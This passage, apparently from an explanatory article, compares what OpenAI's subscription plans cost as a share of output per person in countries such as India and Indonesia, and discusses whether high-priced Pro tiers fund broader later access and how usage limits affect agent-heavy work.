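| Indonesia | 4.9% | 24% | 49% |
| India | 8.9% | 44% | 89% |

A typical person earns less than output per person, so these percentages probably understate the burden. Local prices and taxes also vary. In its January 2026 price list, OpenAI mentioned local pricing only for Go. Go cost about $60 a year in India, or 2.2% of output per person, which by this measure made it almost as expensive for an Indian as Pro 200 was for an American.

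The usual reply is that early buyers pay for everyone else's later access. The delays described above partly support this, since most features on the list reached Plus within about two months, and ordinary models matched Pro models' test scores in one to four months. A year after Pro launched, even free users could select reasoning with GPT-5.2, which had higher published scores than o1 pro mode. OpenAI may have measured GPT-5.2's scores with more reasoning than free users got, but the gap was large.

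There is less evidence that Pro subscribers paid for this. Altman said the plan lost money at first, and Plus and business customers brought in far more revenue. Advertising now contributes too. The high price may have helped by limiting the number of users while computing was scarce, which would have let OpenAI release an expensive feature early and expand access to it as running costs fell.

How much a delay matters depends on what people use the model for. A patient who wants to understand a blood test loses little by using a model a few months behind the best. For two small companies bidding for the same contract, or two researchers racing to publish, those months could decide who wins. People on cheaper plans can also keep getting better models and still be behind, because there will always be a newer one.

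Plus subscribers now have Astra and dots, but Pro 200 still includes about twenty times as much Work and Codex usage as Plus does. A programmer on Pro can have agents try several versions of a program overnight, while one on Plus may have to choose which version to try. Free and Go users don't have Work on the web or on their phones, according to OpenAI's July launch notes. As agents take on more paid work, the amount of computing a person can afford may matter more than how soon they get the newest model.
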